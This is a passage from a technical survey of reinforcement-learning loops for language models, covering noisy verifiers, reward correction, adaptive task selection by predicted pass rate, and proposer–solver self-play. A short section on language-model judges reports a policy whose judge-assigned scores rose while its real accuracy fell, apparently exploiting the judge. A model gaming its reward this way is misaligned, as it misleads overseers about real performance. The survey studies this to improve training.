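| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
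| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory, but the runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. At the same J, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. One likely reason is that most programs were wrong at the start. When about 13% of programs are correct, accepting 70% of the wrong ones makes about 61% of all verdicts wrong, while rejecting 70% of the correct ones makes only 9% wrong.

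Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for verifier errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with 16 rollouts each, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. In the main experiment, they added noise by flipping every test result in some groups. Without noise, the average score on held-out problems late in training was 0.890. It fell by less than one point when they flipped up to 20% of groups, and by two points at 30%. At 40%, the best score was eight points lower than without noise. The title overstates the evidence, since the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points.

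Flipping whole groups is also a mild test for a loop that learns from disagreement within a group, because it can reverse a real contrast but can't create one in a uniform group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate. False disagreement may explain much of the gap, since flipping individual rollouts at that rate makes a group of 16 failures look mixed 81% of the time. The 0.864 score comes from only two runs.

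The amount of repetition also differs between the studies. Plesner and colleagues went through their small task set more than 30 times and drew new errors each time, so mistakes on any one problem could average out, whereas a wrong stored answer repeats the same mistake on every pass. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced all the correct answers with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy on MATH-500 was nine points lower than with clean data. The effect of wrong rewards also depends on the policy being trained. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% after training with flipped rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with flips on 30%.

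Plesner and colleagues also used language models as judges, whose errors are less artificial. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for running the tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This looks like a policy exploiting its judge, but each result comes from one run, and they did not identify an exploit.

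Neither coding study lists a disagreement filter among its training settings, though Rad and colleagues selected their problems for quality. Chakma and colleagues discarded uniform groups but did not vary the oracle's errors. These experiments therefore don't test whether filtering makes a noisy oracle more harmful.

### Correcting the rewards

If the error rates are known, a loop can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

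$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

where ρ₀ is the rate of false acceptances and ρ₁ the rate of false rejections. With rates of 10% and 20%, an accepted rollout gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. These average to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as they should.

Ordinary GRPO would undo this correction, because a fixed rescaling of the rewards doesn't change its advantages. The researchers therefore apply the correction after the point where GRPO would normalise the rewards.

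The forward correction needs only the rate of false rejections. If that rate is 20%, every accepted rollout gets a weight of 0.2 and every rejected one gets −0.8, regardless of the rest of the group. A group whose rollouts are all accepted or all rejected therefore still affects the policy, and a disagreement filter, which removes such groups, would discard part of the intended update. The description of the experiments mentions no such filter.

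In one test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. It always gave the same verdict on the same response to a given problem. Training without correction lowered average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both formats. This suggests that J alone is not a sufficient guide when errors depend on something the policy can change. Accuracy reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's normalisation, which may account for some of the gain.

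### The cost of more verdicts

Another option is to get three independent verdicts on each rollout and take the majority. In the invented pool, this would reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and the share of false contrasts from 58% to about 19%. This is about as good as the two-and-two rule and keeps more tasks with rare successes, but it triples the number of judgements.

Rechecking only the minority verdicts in each group takes fewer judgements. An impossible task averages 0.4 false acceptances per group of eight. If the loop requires a second acceptance for each, the chance of a false contrast falls from 34% to 2%. Across the whole pool, the rechecks add an average of about 0.9 judgements per group.

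These savings depend on the second verdict being independent of the first. Rerunning a program check normally gives the same verdict, as does rerunning a judge with its randomness turned off. A judge that accepts a particular phrase will probably accept it again. Using different judges helps less than it would if their verdicts were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provided only about two independent votes, so a loop that runs nine judges could get little more protection than from two independent ones.

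A second oracle of a different kind can catch other mistakes, but it also makes its own. Cai and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected. Adding its acceptances to the rewards gave lower average accuracy than the program alone for three of the four models they trained. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 39.3%. Using the same rechecks to estimate the rate of false rejections, then applying the forward correction, gave 43.1%. This method improved all four models over the program alone, by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

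A random sample of verdicts is enough to estimate an error rate, so there is no need to check every one. However, the method samples only rejected answers, so it would miss a policy that has learned to get wrong answers accepted. Detecting this requires sampling accepted rollouts and checking them with an oracle that doesn't share the weakness. In the experiment with the four-billion-parameter judge, running the actual tests revealed the decline.

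## Adjusting difficulty as the policy improves

A task's difficulty depends on the policy attempting it. The earlier question about the night coach from Paris is easy for a policy that accounts for the time difference and almost impossible for one that never does. Training changes the policy, so a pass rate measured before training goes out of date.

Dynamic sampling avoids this problem by testing every task afresh, but it must generate a full group of responses each time, even when it then discards the group. A loop that predicts which tasks will produce mixed groups can avoid much of this generation.

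### One task over a training run

Suppose the policy starts with a pass rate of 0.02 on the coach question, because it nearly always answers 445 instead of 505. Training raises the pass rate to 0.5 and eventually to 0.98. With groups of eight, two of the earlier filters would keep the question this often:

| Pass rate | Any disagreement | Band of 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.9% | 1.0% |
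| 0.1 | 57.0% | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.9 | 57.0% | 18.7% |
| 0.98 | 14.9% | 1.0% |

At first, dynamic sampling keeps the question about one in seven times the loop draws it, when a rollout happens to allow for the time difference. Most of the early improvement therefore has to come from other tasks, such as easier questions about time zones. When the pass rate reaches 0.5, dynamic sampling keeps the question almost every time. At 0.98, it again keeps the question about one time in seven, when a rollout happens to fail. The band filter almost never keeps the question at the initial pass rate or at 0.98.

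A question may be useful for training for only a short period. If its pass rate p rises from 2% to 98% over 1,000 steps, with the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), increasing at a constant rate, the pass rate is between 20% and 80% for only about 360 of those steps. If a filter tests the question only once, with eight rollouts before training, there is an 85% chance that all eight fail and the filter permanently discards the question.

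In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a loop that measured every problem's pass rate with the starting model and used those estimates to select problems throughout training. This worked reasonably well at first, but then both the estimates and the policy became less accurate.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, found a similar disadvantage. They trained five models both with a filter applied only before training and with GRESO, which uses training results to update its choices. Both methods used about the same number of rollouts, but average scores were 1.2 to 9.4 points lower with the fixed filter.

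### Estimating the pass rate from past results

Each group of rollouts that the loop trains on also measures the task's pass rate, so recording it takes almost no extra work. Before generating any rollouts for a task, GRESO (Zheng et al., 2025) uses the task's past rewards to set the probability of skipping it.

Wu and colleagues' own method, HIVE, starts with a rule of this type. It gives each task a score of e^z, where e is a number between 0 and 1, and z counts the task's consecutive uniform groups and resets to zero after a mixed one. If e is 0.5, three uniform groups in a row reduce the score to 0.125. HIVE keeps separate values of e for tasks that always pass and tasks that always fail, and lowers each value when its type of uniform group becomes too common.

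This count treats one pass in eight and four passes in eight alike. MoPPS, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, instead keeps a probability distribution over each task's pass rate. It uses a beta distribution, whose two parameters α and β act as counts of passes and failures. Both start at 1, which treats every pass rate as equally likely. After a group of G rollouts with s passes, the new values are

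$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + G - s$$

Here α₀ and β₀ are the starting values, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much old evidence counts. The estimated pass rate is α/(α + β).

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the coach question's first three groups contained zero, zero and one pass. The formula then gives α = 2 and β = 14, for an estimated pass rate of 0.125. The next group has four passes out of eight:

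$$\alpha' = 0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 1 + 4 = 5.5, \qquad \beta' = 0.5 \times 14 + 0.5 \times 1 + 4 = 11.5$$

The estimate rises to 0.32, whereas it would be 0.18 if all 32 rollouts counted equally. With a lower λ, the estimate follows the policy more quickly, but one lucky group also changes it more.

To choose a batch, MoPPS draws a random value from each candidate's distribution and takes the tasks whose values are closest to 0.5. The chance of drawing a value above 0.4 for the coach question was about 0.5% before the fourth group and about 24% after it. For a task that the policy has never attempted, the chance is 60%, so the rule also favours tasks for which there is little evidence.

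MoPPS discounts old evidence only when it trains on a task again. If it skips the coach question for 300 steps, the uncertainty in its estimate doesn't grow, even though the policy has changed. A low estimate can therefore keep a task out of the batch long after the policy has become able to learn from it. Even without selection, a loop that trains on 128 of 17,000 problems per step returns to each one only about every 133 steps.

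There is also no history at the start of training. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that methods of this kind have to spend compute on rollouts before they have any basis for selection, and that many of those early groups are uniform.

### Allowing for drift

KGPS, from Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, makes old estimates less certain even when the loop does not revisit the task. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. For each task, the filter stores an estimate of the log-odds of success and a variance, P, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. After every policy update, it increases the variance of every task by

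$$Q_t = \gamma\,\lVert\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\rVert$$

where the part in bars is the size of the change in the policy's parameters and γ is a constant that the designer chooses. When a new group arrives, the filter moves the estimate a fraction P/(P + R) of the way to the observed log-odds. R is the variance expected from a small sample. A long-neglected task has a large P, so its next result nearly replaces the old estimate.

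KGPS ranks tasks by p(1−p), averaged over the pass rates p that the estimate allows. This value peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. If the coach question's pass rate is known to be 0.02, the question scores about 0.02. If the estimate instead has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the question scores about 0.05, because its pass rate might now be much higher. As the variance of the estimate grows, the question eventually outranks tasks that the policy has recently solved every time.

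The filter treats a pass rate as equally likely to rise or fall, so its predictions include no upward trend as the policy improves. While a task is skipped, its estimated pass rate stays the same and the uncertainty grows. Any improvement shows up in the estimate only when the policy attempts the task again.

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the predicted and observed pass rates differed by about 0.15 on average with KGPS and 0.40 with MoPPS, partly because MoPPS uses random draws as its predictions. Linking the added variance to the size of the policy update also seemed to help, since keeping it constant reduced accuracy from 73.8% to 72.6% on a small Qwen3 model.

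### Predicting from the text or the current policy

A trained predictor can estimate the difficulty of a task that the policy has never attempted, which helps when a loop keeps adding new tasks. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (DEPO), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use BERT, a small language model, to read each question and predict the share of rollouts that will pass. They train the predictor alongside the policy, on the results of the same rollouts. DEPO keeps only questions with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8, but it leaves this filter off for the first 100 steps because the early predictions are unreliable.

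The predictor takes only the question as input, so it can miss difficulties that the wording does not reveal. For example, the coach question looks much like the easier train question. Zhao and colleagues trained the predictor to rank harder questions below easier ones, partly to stop it from giving every question a middling score. When they gave this ranking goal too much weight, the filter discarded too many useful questions and accuracy fell.

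In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), another small predictor, GPS, matched dynamic sampling while using only 31% to 34% as many rollouts. GPS also works with continuous scores, selecting prompts with high predicted variance. It did better than random selection in that setting, but the task was a number puzzle, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended requests, where a wide spread of scores may come from a faulty prompt.

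HIVE combines history with a check on the current policy. After its first step reduces the pool, it runs each remaining prompt through the policy without generating an answer. It measures entropy, which is the policy's uncertainty about each next token of the prompt, and keeps the half of the prompts with the highest average entropy. This check added only 0.82 seconds per training iteration.

The wording of a question can be hard to predict even when its answer is not. For example, an unusual place name could raise the entropy of the coach question without making it harder. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that prompts and responses will usually have the same ranking by entropy, but it assumes a nearly linear relation between the two, so the case for the check rests mainly on experiments.

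A loop can also begin with a few probe rollouts, as VIGOR does. Suppose it samples four and adds another four only if the first four include both passes and failures. At a pass rate of 0.02, this cuts the average number of rollouts from 8 to 4.3, but it also cuts the chance of finding a mixed group from 14.9% to 7.8%. At a pass rate of 0.5, the loop loses one group in eight. Probes measure the current policy directly, but a few of them cannot reliably distinguish a task the policy cannot solve from one it occasionally solves.

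### How much prediction saves

The table compares four of these methods with dynamic sampling. GRESO's figures come from Wu and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy is the average across each study's mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Policy | Cost with prediction | Cost with dynamic sampling | Accuracy with prediction | Accuracy with dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPPS | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 287,000 rollouts | 1,147,000 rollouts | 62.2% | 62.4% |
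| KGPS | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 296,000 rollouts | 1,744,000 rollouts | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| GRESO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.3 million rollouts | 13.1 million rollouts | 58.6% | 57.8% |
| HIVE | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3.9 million rollouts | 13.1 million rollouts | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The DEPO paper reports computing time instead. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model took 530 GPU hours with DEPO and 905 with the full DAPO method, and the average scores were 39.4% and 39.8%, respectively. Replacing only DAPO's dynamic sampling with DEPO's filter gave an average score of 40.3%, also in 530 GPU hours.

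Cutting rollouts reduces training time by a smaller percentage. KGPS used 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling but took 67% less time (11.9 hours instead of 36.5), because policy updates still take time and the extra rollouts in dynamic sampling run partly in parallel. Similarly, HIVE used 70% fewer rollouts but reduced total training time by 57%.

The size of the saving also depends on the data and the policy. GRESO needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling in its original evaluation, but only 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer when Wu and colleagues ran it on five models. Gholipour and colleagues caution that reported speedups depend on the conditions of the original studies.

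Results for MoPPS show how much those conditions matter. It came within 0.2 points of dynamic sampling in Qu and colleagues' experiments, but was 7.2 points behind in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, which used the same starting model and also trained on MATH. Over the five benchmarks that both studies used, Zhu and colleagues' MoPPS run averaged 52.5%, below the 55.0% that Qu and colleagues measured for the model before any training. The two studies may have tested the models differently, but something in Zhu and colleagues' setup seems to have hurt both MoPPS and random selection, which makes KGPS's lead on this model hard to interpret. On the two Qwen3 models, KGPS led MoPPS by about 1.6 points.

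HIVE's 1.9-point lead over dynamic sampling in the table comes mostly from MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling scored 82.9%. On the other five benchmarks, they averaged 53.1% and 52.8%. It is therefore safer to conclude that HIVE preserved accuracy while using less compute than to claim it improved accuracy.

Ordinary GRPO with randomly chosen tasks is harder to beat on compute, because it also generates no extra rollouts. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares it with a prompt filter at equal training time. The filter draws 24 candidate prompts, runs the model over each once, and trains on eight. It kept most of its lead over GRPO after the researchers counted the time for these checks. Choosing eight of the 24 at random gave results within two points of ordinary GRPO, so the gain came from which prompts the filter chose, not from moving through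 the data three times as fast.

### Dropping tasks and bringing them back

When the predictor rates a task as very easy or very hard, the training loop can either keep the task or drop it. SRPO, a method from 2025, drops tasks that the policy has solved but keeps those it has failed, since the policy may solve them later. This suits the early stages of a task like the coach question, but SRPO also keeps impossible tasks, which use rollouts throughout training.

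Several methods leave every task some chance of returning. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) usually trains on the question with the highest predicted value in a random pool, but with a small probability ε it picks a question from the pool at random. HIVE never lets the history score fall below 0.01. That floor alone does little, since a task with a 1% chance per pass through the data would probably not return in ten passes, but HIVE also raises the chance for tasks on which earlier responses were uncertain.

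A loop can also keep a task but change its number of rollouts, as VIP does when it reduces a task's rollout budget. AdaRoll-GRPO, from *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), decides after each rollout which task to sample next. In the paper's illustration, four questions share 16 rollouts. Two questions produce different verdicts after two rollouts each, so the other two receive five and seven. The extra rollouts give a rare success more chances to appear, but at a pass rate of 0.98 or 0.02, even seven rollouts produce different verdicts only 13% of the time.

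*CERO* (2026) concentrates its budget on tasks with intermediate predicted pass rates and can use more of it at some points in training than at others. Over ten stages of training, its predictions correlated at 0.77 with the variation in rewards observed later. Ten points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but they suggest that the predictions are informative.

If a task is permanently removed, as in ReNCE, and the policy later forgets how to solve it, the training loop gets no new results that would show this. No predictor can solve that problem. Dynamic sampling would detect the change, because a fall in the pass rate from 0.98 to 0.9 would raise the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 57%.

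Occasional checks on removed tasks can provide the same warning with little compute. Suppose a loop tries 100 of them once each and treats five or more failures as a sign of forgetting. If the average pass rate is still 98%, the check gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. If it has fallen to 90%, the check detects the decline about 98% of the time. The 100 rollouts are about a tenth of a batch of 128 tasks with eight rollouts each.

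A selector can also keep choosing a task on which the policy can't improve. If a request to return an order is vague, an agent will guess right about half the time, however well it learns to use the shop's tools. A selector that aims for a pass rate of 0.5 will rank this task near the top for the whole run. A loop could flag tasks whose pass rates stay in the middle while those of similar tasks rise, and recheck their validity.

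### Hard problems and forgotten easy ones

As a policy improves, fewer problems in the task set remain hard for it, and a selector that drops solved problems spends more of its training on the hard ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of concentrated training on hard problems. They removed MATH problems that a trained model still could not solve and divided the rest by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them. They trained separate models with GRPO for 512 steps and measured the percentage of test problems that each solved at least once in 128 attempts.

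| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

Training on hard problems raised the score slightly on two of the three benchmarks, while training on easy problems or the full set lowered it on all three. The gain on MATH-500 is only about one problem, so the advantage over the other training sets is more convincing than the improvement over the starting model. The policy made little progress on the hard training problems.

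The hard-only training then continued to 2,048 steps. The model kept improving on test problems that the starting model had never solved, but its overall score fell because it gradually lost the ability to solve easier ones. An average over all the problems would hide the improvement on the hardest ones.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress to a bias towards what the model learned before reinforcement learning. They found that models trained with GRPO or DAPO stay so close to their starting point that a linear approximation predicts their outputs well. In their view, hard problems require larger changes to the model's internal features, and those changes eventually damage what it already does well. A small image classifier showed the same pattern. Training on rare classes initially widened the range of images it could classify, then narrowed that range as errors on common classes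 increased.

The experiment used a fixed set of hard problems, whereas an adaptive selector moves to new ones as the policy improves, so the results don't show how much a policy trained with a method like KGPS would forget. They are still a reason to keep some solved tasks in the batch, especially when training is long. This fits the earlier finding that a model still made small, steady gains from problems it had solved eight times out of eight.

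### When preference data arrive in rounds

Pang and colleagues' loop, which trains on preference pairs in rounds, samples 30 solutions to every problem, so it could measure every pass rate directly at the start of each round. A group of 30 also contains both successes and failures over a wider range of pass rates. For a task with a pass rate of 0.02, a group of 30 includes at least one success 45% of the time, compared with 15% for a group of eight.

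Predicting pass rates could still save some of that sampling, but past results would be less useful because the latest ones are a full round old, and the policy changes far more in a round than in one GRPO step. MoPPS would need to discount old evidence more heavily, and KGPS would need to add much more variance to each task's estimated pass rate before choosing the next set.

The selection then has to last for thousands of updates. Zhao and colleagues criticize Polaris for this, which retests the training problems only in stages, removing those that have become trivial or are still too hard. The policy keeps changing between stages, but the task set doesn't. DPO partly adjusts for this by giving less weight to pairs that the policy has learned to rank correctly. But it cannot add a pair for a task that the policy failed on all 30 attempts at the start of the round, even if the policy learns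 to solve it halfway through.

It may therefore make sense to choose somewhat harder tasks at the start of a round, because the policy may soon master a task with a pass rate of 0.8 but has more room to improve on one at 0.2. None of these studies tests this, and harder tasks need more rollouts to produce any accepted responses.

Dropping a task also does more harm when there are few rounds. In a loop with four rounds, a task dropped after the first misses three-quarters of the training. If it has a 1% chance of returning in each later round, it has only a 3% chance of returning at all, so a random floor that works over hundreds of visits is of little use here. Retesting the whole set at the start of each round is more reliable, and it needs no extra rollouts in a loop like Pang and colleagues', which already samples every problem.

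## Training a model to propose tasks

A selector can choose only among existing tasks. If none is slightly easier than the night coach question, predicting pass rates won't create one. A generator can add tasks, but the generators described so far don't learn from how the policy performs on the tasks they add. Even eva doesn't train the model that rewrites its prompts.

A proposer–solver loop trains both models, or one model in both roles:

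1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks.
2. The solver attempts each task several times, and the oracle judges the attempts.
3. The loop turns each task's pass rate into a reward and updates the proposer to make highly rewarded tasks more likely.
4. The loop trains the solver on the tasks and starts again.

Training a model to propose tasks turns the filter into an objective. If the filter passes a faulty task, the proposer is rewarded for it and learns to write more tasks like it, so a fault that was rare at first can spread through the task set. Without this training, the same mistake wastes some rollouts but doesn't make the fault more common.

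### Four rewards compared

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use what they call a learnability reward. If p̂ is the share of the solver's attempts that pass, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat p = 0 \text{ or } \hat p = 1 \\ 1-\hat p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that peaks when half the attempts pass:

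$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

R-Zero has no stored answer to check against, so its p̂ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one.

The proposer and solver in Language Self-Play have opposite goals. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, write this as a minimax game, in which the proposer tries to minimise the reward that the solver tries to maximise:

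$$\min_{\text{proposer}}\ \max_{\text{solver}}\ E[R(q,a)]$$

R(q, a) is the oracle's score for answer a to task q. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. If verdicts were pass-or-fail, this would be −p̂.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) uses R-Zero's formula but sets the result to 0 for invalid tasks. A valid task has the right format, passes checks written for its type, and comes with an answer from the proposer that matches the solver's most common answer.

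| Observed pass rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Language Self-Play | Skill Self-Play, if the format and type checks pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1, if the answers match |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

R-Zero's p̂ can't be zero because at least one answer always matches the most common one. Skill Self-Play's reward at a success rate of 0.1 would be 0.2 without the validity check. But with ten attempts, that rate means only one answer is correct. A single correct answer cannot be the most common, so the task counts as invalid.

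Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play reward the proposer differently, in effect, only for tasks that the solver never passes. Language Self-Play gives those tasks its highest reward, while Absolute Zero gives them none. Both subtract an average reward before updating the proposer, so adding 1 to every figure in the Language Self-Play column would not change the update. The column would then read 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which matches Absolute Zero's column except for the first figure.

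Absolute Zero's reward therefore jumps from 0 to nearly 1 with the first success. If the solver makes n independent attempts at a task with a true pass rate of p, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = (1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the average reward peaks at a pass rate of about 0.26, and tasks with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5 receive almost the same average reward (0.47 and 0.50). The formula is also sensitive to oracle errors, because one wrongly accepted attempt in eight raises the reward for an impossible task from 0 to 0.875. Under a formula that peaks at a pass rate of one half, the same error raises the reward to 0.25.

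R-Zero justifies its choice of peak with a theoretical result. For pass-or-fail rewards, the divergence between the solver and an optimal policy is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), where β is a constant. This lower bound is highest when p is 0.5, but that doesn't show that tasks at 0.5 teach the most, because a solver that passes a task 10% of the time may still be further from optimal than one that passes it half the time.

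### Answers without human labels

Absolute Zero gets its answers by running code. The proposer might write a program that returns the minutes between two clock times, together with the inputs 22:50 and 06:15. Python runs the program and returns 445. The loop can turn this into three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program return 445. Any such input passes.
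- **Induction:** write a program from a short description and some example inputs and outputs. It must also work on examples that the solver hasn't seen.

The program ignores the time difference between Paris and London, but 445 is still the right answer, because the task is only to say what the program returns. The loop rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. It starts from one program that returns its input unchanged, and adds each valid proposal to a store. For deduction and abduction, it shows the proposer several stored tasks and asks for a different one. The labels are nearly always right, but every task is about a short program.

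R-Zero writes mathematics questions in words, so it can't check answers by running a program. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, and R-Zero keeps the question if between three and seven of the ten answers match it. This resembles the self-consistency filter described earlier, except that R-Zero also discards questions on which eight or more answers agree. Discarding these questions keeps the set informative but makes its labels less reliable, because the labels with the most agreement are the most likely to be right.

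Suppose the correct answer to the original coach question is 505, but six of the solver's ten answers are 445, three are 505 and one is something else. The proposer receives a reward of 0.8. The question enters training with 445 as its label, so the solver learns to avoid the correct answer.

### Results with and without a trained proposer

Absolute Zero's best 7-billion-parameter model started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model. Training raised its average score from 40.2% to 50.4% across three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, with the two subjects weighted equally. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although none of the training tasks were ordinary mathematics problems.

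Zhao and colleagues point out that this average is 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. But that model started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same model, it averaged 46.8%, which is 1.8 points below the earlier model. Three of the models trained on mathematics data also scored higher in mathematics than Absolute Zero's 39.1%. The results show that self-written tasks can compete with curated ones, but the claim that they surpass curated tasks depends on the choice of starting model.

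R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9% in three rounds. The model's average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3% to 31.2%. The paper's abstract gives the gain on general reasoning as 7.54 points, but its table shows 4.81.

Each of these studies also has a run that trains the solver but not the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison for Absolute Zero's reward.

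| Experiment | Starting model | Before training | Proposer not trained | Proposer trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, mathematics | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Skill Self-Play, tool use | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 60.2 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| Absolute Zero's reward in *CompassPlay*, coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 46.6 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
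| Absolute Zero's reward in *CompassPlay*, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

In every row except R-Zero's smaller model, most of the improvement came without training the proposer, and in the last row, training it didn't help at all. An untrained proposer can still change. In Absolute Zero, it shares its weights with the solver, so it changes as the solver learns. Even so, the reward formula seems to matter less than a steady supply of new tasks. In Absolute Zero, no longer showing the proposer earlier tasks lowered performance by 3.0 points, about twice as much as not training it.

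Skill Self-Play also tested training the proposer on rewards from a fixed solver, which became outdated as the real solver improved. This lowered the average by 3.0 points, while keeping the proposer fixed lowered it by 2.1. Training the proposer on outdated pass rates was therefore no better than leaving it untrained, and possibly worse.

### How accurate R-Zero's labels are

The R-Zero paper contains two sets of figures for label accuracy, one based on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's. Both are for the four-billion-parameter model:

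| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

By the third round, somewhere between a third and a half of the labels were wrong. The GPT-4o figures come from 200 questions per round, which gives a margin of error of up to seven points. The two models also make mistakes, so the true level is uncertain, but both sets of figures fall steadily.

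The solver's average score rose by 5.5 points in the first round, when the labels were most accurate, and by only about one point in the next two, before falling in the fourth. Wrong labels may have contributed to the decline, but Huang and colleagues found no single level of label accuracy at which R-Zero starts to fail. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the larger model was still improving at 48.8%. The researchers suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce the variety of the model's outputs or amplify its biases.

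Using one model to both propose and solve tasks worsened results. Label accuracy fell to 32.6% by the third round, and the average mathematics score peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. According to *SPADE* (2026), Tool-R0, a similar system for tool use, also worked better with separate models. Absolute Zero can use one model for both roles more safely because its answers come from Python rather than from the solver's votes.

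### Faults that a proposer can learn

**Repetition.** If one kind of question earns a high reward, the proposer can keep writing it. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by overlapping word sequences and subtracts from each question's reward a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. Removing this penalty lowered the average mathematics score by 3.3 points and the average general score by 2.4. The penalty compares only wording within a single batch, so the proposer can still avoid it by rephrasing a problem or repeating it in a later batch.

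Skill Self-Play encourages variety through a library of "skills", which are packages of rules, examples and checks for particular kinds of task. It adds about 20 skills in each round and retires those whose tasks have become too easy. Tasks written without the library clustered around fewer subjects and became easier, with an average pass rate of 0.70, versus 0.57 for tasks written from skills. But a model trained only on tasks written from skills did worse on API-Bank, a test of tool use, than one trained on a set in which half the tasks were written without them.

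An ambiguous question with two reasonable readings, like the vague request to return an order, can have a pass rate of about one half. R-Zero gives the proposer its maximum reward for such a question and keeps the question. Huang and colleagues argue that R-Zero's filter removes ambiguous questions because the answers to them agree so little. The filter does remove questions whose answers scatter widely, but an even split between two readings falls in the middle of the range of pass rates it keeps.

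Ambiguity also complicates the evidence that R-Zero's questions get harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's, as judged by GPT-4o, but questions with no single right answer would also lower the score. The original model's scores rose and then fell, at 48%, 52.5% and 44% over the three rounds.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver. Disagreement may identify questions that depend on a skill only some versions have, but ambiguous questions can also cause it.

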